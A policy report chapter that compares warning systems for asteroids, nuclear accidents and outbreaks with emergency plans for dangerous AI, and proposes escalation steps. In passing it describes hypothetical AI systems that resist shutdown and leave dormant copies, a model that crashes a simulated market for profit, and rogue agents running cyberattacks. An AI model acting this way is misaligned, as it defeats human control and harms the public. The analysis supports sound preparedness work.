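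The first test came with an asteroid called 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on December 27, 2024. Three centres, run by NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and a group in Italy, separately calculated a chance of about 0.05% that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reports that their first estimates differed by less than 20%. The estimates were so close to the threshold between two levels of the Torino Scale, which rates impact hazards, that this small difference led two centres to put the asteroid at level 1 while NASA's put it at 0.

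| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | 1.2% | The estimate crosses the warning threshold |
| January 29 | 1.3% | IAWN notifies SMPAG and the UN space office |
| January 31 | 1.3% | SMPAG decides that it is too early to act |
| February 5 | 1.6% | SMPAG decides that recommending missions is premature |
| February 18 | 3.1% | The estimate reaches its peak |
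| February 23 | 0.004% | IAWN sends the all-clear the next day |

The estimated chance of a hit rose for weeks even though the asteroid was never going to hit Earth. To see why, suppose an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long. If every point is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths, and Earth is still on it, so the chance rises to 3%. Further observations shorten the line until it no longer includes Earth, and the chance falls almost to zero. A rising estimate therefore won't necessarily keep rising. At 3%, there is still a 97% chance that better data will show a miss.

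IAWN waited for all three centres to agree before it sent the warning, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). This took only about two days. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the probability of impact, the likely size, the regions at risk and the date by which astronomers would know more. It said the probability could rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1%. The UN office passed the warning to all 193 member states on January 30.

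On February 4, IAWN (2025) decided that it would send another formal notice if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid went out of view around April. People who had received the warning could therefore expect to hear when it no longer applied. After the chance fell below 1%, IAWN waited three days to make sure the drop was real, then sent its *Final Notification* (2025).

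Having several centres also protected the system against bad luck. That January, wildfires near Los Angeles destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced the laboratory to shut down a server. A new US administration was also taking office, with staff who did not know the notification procedures.

SMPAG's members had also been practising. They had met weekly since August 2024 to plan a response to an imaginary asteroid, until 2024 YR4 interrupted them. But they did not start planning a mission to the real one. Astronomers estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres across, so it was unclear whether it exceeded the 50-metre limit. The James Webb Space Telescope later put it at about 60 metres, but by then the danger had passed. When asked at an October meeting of IAWN (2025) how the real case had differed from an exercise, SMPAG's chair replied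 that they "never got that far".

Waiting was sensible, because any impact was almost eight years away and astronomers expected much better data within weeks. But the case shows that a numerical threshold can start a discussion without settling what happens next. The chair also said that a response starting in 2026 would have been extremely challenging, though not necessarily too late.

In *Enabling planetary defense*, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026) called the episode "the activation of a plan to make a plan". They pointed out that nobody has a clear mandate to deflect an asteroid, and that IAWN and SMPAG cannot enforce their recommendations. The decision to deflect could be very contentious, because a deflection that fell short could move the impact from one country to another. The area at risk from 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. Using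 a nuclear explosive might also violate the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Governments have therefore agreed on the warning and left the hardest decision for later. Marboe, Steinkogler and Soucek (2021), in *Legal Aspects of Planetary Defence*, list several existing international instruments that support a duty to warn other states about an asteroid. One is Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which the astronomers had used to justify notifying the UN Secretary-General of an alien signal.

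The asteroid also posed a danger that the thresholds didn't cover. After astronomers had ruled out a collision with Earth, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to about 4%. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* cites studies suggesting that debris from the Moon could briefly increase the flow of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit up to 1,000-fold. That could threaten satellites, but the people who drafted the thresholds had been thinking of damage on the ground. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reports that in March 2026 new observations ruled out a lunar impact.

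### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded early on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. On the morning of April 28, a worker set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark power plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Swedes soon worked out that the radioactive material had come from the Soviet Union, which acknowledged the accident that evening.

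Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather that will carry the material.

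The convention entered into force 30 days after three states had agreed to be bound, so the first members did not have to wait for a large group to join. It does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may do so voluntarily, and the five main nuclear powers of the time said that they would.

The convention has no penalty for failing to report an accident. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but they may opt out of this when they join. They can also argue about when the duty to report applies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106, and calculations pointed to a source in the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no state reported one. The amounts that reached the rest of Europe were too small to endanger health, so a state that knew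 the source could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states, including every member of the World Health Organization (WHO). Until 2005, an older version required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new disease, SARS, began spreading in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it. China first reported the outbreak to the WHO the following February.

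The 2005 version replaced the short list with a general test. Officials ask whether an event has a serious effect on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require a report. The test is close to the general clause that AI companies lack, because a disease nobody has seen before can still trigger the duty to notify.

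A state must report an event to the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it. National officials have up to 48 hours for the assessment, so the report can come three days after they learn of the event. News of an outbreak may take much longer than that to reach them. The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but the WHO did not hear about it until the following March, mainly because local doctors had not recognized the disease.

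States also sometimes have reasons to delay reporting. On December 31, 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on January 1 and received an answer on January 3, although the regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. Prompt reporting can hurt the country that does it. When South Africa quickly reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days, which gave other governments a reason to delay their own reports.

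The International Health Regulations deal with reluctant states by letting the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors. The WHO can then ask the state to confirm the report and, if the state will not cooperate, share the information with other countries when the risk justifies it. The WHO's director-general can declare an international emergency after consulting experts, even if the state objects. But the resulting recommendations are not binding, and a state that reports late faces no fine.

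| | Asteroids | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 1% chance of impact by an object over 10 metres across | A release that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Two of four criteria, or one of four listed diseases |
| Deadline | No fixed number of hours | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment |
| Who hears first | SMPAG and the UN space office | States at risk and the IAEA | WHO |
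| What follows | The UN office tells member states, and SMPAG considers missions | The state supplies data and answers questions | WHO checks the report and may declare an emergency |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | None |

### Why states accepted these plans

The most obvious difference from SETI is that people had already died from some of these dangers, but disasters don't fully explain the agreements. Chernobyl led to a treaty within months, and SARS gave new urgency to a revision of the health regulations that had begun in 1995. A fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957 also spread radioactive material to other countries, but no such treaty followed. For asteroids, experts were already calling for agreed criteria and procedures in 2008, and the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded only in the month when the UN working group made its recommendation.

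A disaster may do most to produce an agreement when a draft already exists. In 1985, a year before Chernobyl, the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents that might cross borders, and the drafters of the convention could build on them. The Academy hoped its own texts would be used in a similar way, and suggested that the UN committee might devote more time to them after a confirmed signal. Adopting a text in advance is much better than keeping it on file, but even an unadopted draft could save time.

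A measurable trigger doesn't explain much about why governments reach these agreements. Plans for asteroids have one, but governments also accepted a nuclear convention that doesn't define how much radiation matters and health regulations that depend on officials' judgement. Vague wording may even have made agreement easier, because each state could expect some say in how it was applied. It caused problems later, when nobody reported the ruthenium and states argued over which outbreaks counted.

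An existing agency helped with accidents and epidemics, since the IAEA and the WHO already had staff, budgets and contacts in national governments. But the asteroid groups, IAWN and SMPAG, were new, and SETI did have a suitable agency available, the UN office that filed the Academy's paper in 2000 and sent out the asteroid warning in 2025. The asteroid groups also had NASA and ESA to chair them and do much of the work. No space agency did this for SETI, and the US Congress had cancelled NASA's own search for alien signals in 1993.

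The size of the demand is a better but incomplete explanation. All three systems mainly call for states to share information, whereas the draft Second Protocol called on them not to transmit, or help anyone else transmit, without consultation. But the health regulations are also demanding. States must build laboratories and surveillance systems, and many missed the original 2012 deadline. The draft Second Protocol, by contrast, was non-binding and would have changed almost nothing for most governments, because they had no plans to contact aliens.

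States seem to care more about what they get in return. A country that reports an outbreak can expect its neighbours to report theirs, and any country might one day need a warning about fallout or an asteroid. A government that refrained from messaging aliens would get only the same restraint from other countries, and the danger might not exist. This also helps explain why nobody wanted to go first.

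The health regulations reduce that problem with an unusual rule. A new version adopted by the WHO's assembly binds every member that does not reject it by the deadline. A government can still refuse, as the United States did in 2025 with a set of amendments, but it has to do so openly.

### How an AI finding compares

Dangerous AI capabilities share some of the features that led states to agree on rules for other dangers. Attacks that use a model can easily cross borders, so a government that reports a finding could benefit from other governments' reports. A duty to notify would also be less demanding than a duty to stop. The trigger would be vague, but governments have accepted vague triggers in the nuclear and health rules. An AI rule could also adopt IAWN's practice of promising an all-clear along with the warning.

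The other conditions are weaker for AI. It has national testing bodies but no international agency comparable to the IAEA. The Hugging Face incident was serious, but it did not shock governments as Chernobyl did. Few countries have frontier developers, so most would receive warnings but have none to give. That might make most countries keen to join, but it gives the few with developers less reason to agree.

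The greatest difficulty is that reporting a dangerous model can hurt the country that reports it, as reporting omicron hurt South Africa. A warning about an asteroid does the sender little harm, because nobody is to blame for the asteroid. Governments could reduce the harm to countries that report dangerous models by agreeing beforehand that a prompt report would not by itself lead to trade restrictions.

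They would also need a way to learn about findings that a developer or its government kept quiet. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, and astronomers in many countries can track the same asteroid. A model running inside a company leaves no comparable trace until it causes harm, either by itself or through someone's use of it. An agreement on AI would therefore depend heavily on reports from outside evaluators and employees, and the body that received them would need the power to act on unofficial reports, as the WHO can.

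## Emergency plans for dangerous AI capabilities

A warning about a dangerous model is useful only if the people who receive it know what to do next. Since 2025, researchers have published several emergency plans for AI. Most of them deal with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The plans give more detail about crises that have already begun than about the days after a worrying test result, when the model has harmed nobody and still does what its owners ask.

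### Four plans and what they leave out

In July 2025 RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a plan covering detection, escalation and containment. It found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report risks as well as incidents. California has since required this for catastrophic risks from internal use.

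In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) plans for a later stage, when people have already lost control of AI. He distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic shutdowns that people can quickly reset, like a stock exchange's trading halts. Against a hostile system, officials would first authorize isolating it, then shutting down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cutting off electricity. They would have to eliminate the threat before lifting these measures, because the system might have left dormant copies of itself elsewhere.

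Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his plan and argues that the response should be effective even if both work poorly. That is reasonable for the mildest measures, since isolating a harmless system does little harm, but much harder to accept for the drastic ones, because a false alarm that cut off a country's power could kill people on life support. He does recommend making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, partly so that leaders would be more willing to order a necessary shutdown.

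In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) doubted that anyone can predict which AI crisis will come. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that, like COVID-19, people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues therefore listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, for raters to assess against 28 varied scenarios. For each capability and scenario, raters ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and side effects.

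So far they have rated only 13 of the 65, so the results mainly illustrate the method. A government would usually have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. This makes partial preparation less valuable than it looks. If a government had a 90% chance of having each of the 12 ready, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of having them all ready.

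*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on China's existing emergency management system. Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and recovery. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues would put companies' thresholds and planned safeguards in the first phase and regular capability tests in the second. Companies must already pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public, and regulators could add tests for catastrophic risks. This may be the easiest of the four plans to adopt because officials know the system, but a check before public release comes too late if the company is already using the model internally.

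| Plan | What it assumes | What it recommends | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Warning signs exist, though tests may miss them | Shared criteria, practised escalation and fast containment | The point at which an emergency begins |
| Gruetzemacher | Somebody already knows that control has gone | Circuit-breakers for accidents, gradual escalation against hostile systems | Who confirms the danger, and who may act across borders |
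| Mengesha and colleagues | Nobody can predict the next crisis | Capabilities that help in many scenarios | When to use them, and who owns the planning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Companies can foresee and measure most dangers | Compulsory thresholds, tests and planned safeguards | Dangers that nobody foresaw, and most of the response itself |

### A danger that nobody listed

A finding could get lost if no threshold covers it. Suppose a California company has used a new model internally for six weeks. In a routine test of long-term planning, an evaluator gives the model a simulated stock market and asks it to make money. In seven of ten runs, the model uses only ordinary trades to cause a crash and profits from it. The company's thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, so the result crosses none of them.

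The evaluator first has to decide whether to mention the simulation's result. The simulation may be unrealistic, since real exchanges halt trading after steep price falls. Without a relevant threshold, she may have no duty to tell anyone outside her team, and California's whistleblower protections don't require her to.

Suppose she tells the head of safety, who tells the chief executive. Hundreds of staff now depend on the model, and no rule requires a pause. Even OpenAI's rule giving its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm would not apply, because the model never crossed a security boundary. The chief executive may leave the model running with full access to the internet.

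The company doesn't have to check whether the result is real, either. It could repeat the test at once or put off discussing it until next quarter. An outside AI evaluator might not help much, because most of the people who know whether those trades would crash a real market work at exchanges, banks and financial regulators.

California may not hear about the result for months. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that incident-reporting rules in both the EU and California mostly apply only after harm has occurred. They designed broader criteria and tried them on ten cases, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. Three kinds of event would trigger escalation before any harm: a model helping someone with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model.

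The market result is none of these. Gomez and colleagues also intended their early triggers for dangers that appear while people are using a model, so even their reform would probably miss a test result. The company might mention the finding in its next summary of risks from internal use, up to three months later, though it could argue that the finding doesn't belong there, because California's law singles out weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and this model only traded shares.

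Suppose the chief executive calls Washington anyway. CAISI can test the model but does not supervise markets, and the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which understand markets, have little experience testing frontier models. No agency has to take the case. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about legal authority. Officials could ask the company to stop using the model, but it is unclear whether they could order it to.

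Other governments would also want to know, since the same trades might work in London or Shanghai. The US government has no duty to tell them and might hesitate to, because a warning that an American company could crash the Shanghai exchange may sound like a threat. But staying silent is also risky, because governments could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, as a Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warned.

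Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. This would need no new treaty and might be the fastest way to reach the right officials in many countries, but one of them would first have to choose to tell the Board. Everyone from the evaluator to the foreign ministry could therefore fail to act without clearly breaking a rule.

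### Who should decide, and when

A company and its government could close most of these gaps by agreeing in advance who may start each step and who may end it. These should usually be different people, because those who most want to resume work shouldn't decide when it is safe. For the market case, a plan might look like this:

| When | Step | Who may start it | Who may end it |
|---|---|---|---|
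| First hour | Save the records and cut the model off from money, trading systems and the open internet | The evaluator on duty | A safety lead outside the product team |
| First day | Have a second team repeat the test, and inform the chief executive and board | The safety lead | The safety lead, after the second team reports |
| First three days | Tell a named government contact | The chief executive, or the safety lead if the chief executive refuses | Nobody, because the company can't take back the notice |
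| First two weeks | Have outside specialists test the model in a realistic market, and limit its use until they report | The lead agency | The lead agency, on the specialists' advice |
| First weeks | Warn exchanges and other governments that need to prepare | The lead agency | The same agency, by sending an all-clear |
| Afterwards | Add the ability to the company's thresholds and review the response | The board | The board, after an outside review |

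An evaluator should be able to take the first step without anyone's permission, because it is easy to reverse and an overreaction would inconvenience some colleagues for only a few hours. The later steps are more disruptive and affect more people, so they need more evidence and more senior decision-makers. The government would need new legal powers to carry out its part of the plan, unless the company agreed to those powers by contract.

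The plan also depends on having a lead agency. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis, which requires few resources. But the market case isn't clearly an AI problem or a financial one, so someone must also be responsible for assigning such cases. For the review at the end, Zhang and colleagues recommend a blameless postmortem, which looks for failures without punishing the people involved. An evaluator who waited two days before reporting would then be more likely to admit it.

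### What companies and governments have agreed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would set thresholds for severe risks and explain what they would do if a model reached them. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments. They were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025.

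According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), had still not published one by December 2025. Seventeen Chinese companies signed separate domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but a survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers published the results of their risk evaluations.

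Publishing a framework was easier than keeping to it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its framework's promise to pause, which was close to the strongest promise made in Seoul. The signatories also set their own thresholds and can change them. The Seoul text probably did more to get companies to write policies than to stop them from building models.

Governments have mostly agreed to cooperate on research and testing. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched a network of national AI institutes, which compare their methods and have tested models together. China was not a founding member. The network's evaluators already know one another, so they could pass on a warning quickly, but its founding mission did not require members to warn one another about a dangerous result.

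Others have asked for red lines, which are limits on what AI systems may do and what people may use them for. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, called on governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Red lines would be simpler to explain than most company thresholds, but a government would still need to know when a model had crossed one and what had to happen next. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory partly answers these questions. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" means that a model needs more protection and oversight, and crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. But a list of red lines could miss the market-crashing model just as easily as a list of thresholds could.

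Contacts between the United States and China have moved faster. In May 2026, their presidents agreed to start an official AI dialogue, which the two governments had not held since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from hostile non-state groups (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, the presidents met again in Washington, and their governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

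*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither quoted passage defines an incident. Bessent said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's Caixin essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month. It proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

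| Arrangement | Agreement to talk | Agreement to act |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies explain their thresholds and responses | Companies stop if they can't keep risks below their own thresholds |
| Network of AI institutes | Members compare methods and test models together | None in an emergency |
| US-China dialogue | The two sides exchange views | None announced |
| US-China incident channel | Each side has a way to send a warning | No announced duty to send or answer one |

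Experts disagree about whether the US-China talks should aim for more. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, former US official Chris McGuire wants agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Brookings objects that this treats the dialogue like arms control. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes instead for a way to manage crises, with some agreed red lines.

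Triolo's goal seems more realistic for now. A promise to send a warning within a day would limit neither country's models, and each side would have some reason to keep it, because a misunderstanding could hurt both. It would also be a very small first agreement to act.

### What the exercises revealed

Researchers have tested some of these decisions in exercises with officials and other experts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack was under way and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

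Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They also found they had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Many thought the government would need AI companies to help analyse the attack, because those companies employed most of the experts. That could be a problem if one of the companies had built the agents.

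*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises that put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France through another crisis. In each session, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Officials had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that they had backed the wrong company.

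In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, with few safeguards. The officials could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one developer. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. They preferred to warn the most exposed organizations with specific, practical advice rather than make a general announcement.

AI companies have held exercises too, but they have published little about them. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Many insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress,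 because the companies wanted to shape the laws that would follow. Such planning may be politically sensible, but it does not prepare anyone to contain a model. The companies may also run technical drills that outsiders don't hear about.

The RAND exercises all began with an attack already under way. A cheaper and probably more useful exercise would start with an evaluator's email about a strange test result and record how long the email took to reach someone with the power to act. The United States and China could run the same exercise separately and compare results without revealing anything about real models. The expert quoted by aisafetychina suggested joint or parallel exercises of this general kind.

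### Flexible capacity or fixed triggers

Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should first work out what they need to be able to do, since this doesn't require predicting the next crisis. They also warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block a response. In their pilot, much the same government capabilities ranked highest under most of the strategies they considered, so a government might be able to start preparing before agreeing on which risks mattered most. The market case supports their argument. Nobody had thought to write a threshold for the AI ability involved, but a standing team of AI evaluators and financial experts could have examined it within days.

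Someone would still have had to call that team. Officials in the European exercises spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding, and they named agreed thresholds for escalation among their priorities. The astronomers' experience also suggests that a standing group may lapse if nothing ever requires people to use it.

A weaker response could contain more crises than a stronger one if officials agree to use it in time more often. Suppose a government has a response that would contain 80% of crises if used in time, but officials agree to use it in time in only 30% of them. It would contain 24% of all crises. A response that would contain only 40% if used in time, but that officials used in time in 90% of crises, would contain 36%.

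A quick call alone does not contain a crisis, however. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that could change the outcome without severe side effects, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. They call it "a real limit" that their method does not show when a government should act.

The right kind of trigger depends on the response. Circuit-breakers for accidents need fixed, automatic triggers because people may be too slow to intervene. Officials should have more discretion over shutting down a network, since a mistake could do great harm and no rule written in advance will fit every case. The trigger for consulting experts can be very loose. For instance, a rule could require any evaluator who finds an ability that could plausibly cause severe harm, listed or not, to report it within 24 hours to a team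 that must reply within another 24. A false alarm would take up a day of a few people's time. Governments may need years to build the capacity to contain a dangerous system, but they and the companies could adopt the reporting rule now.
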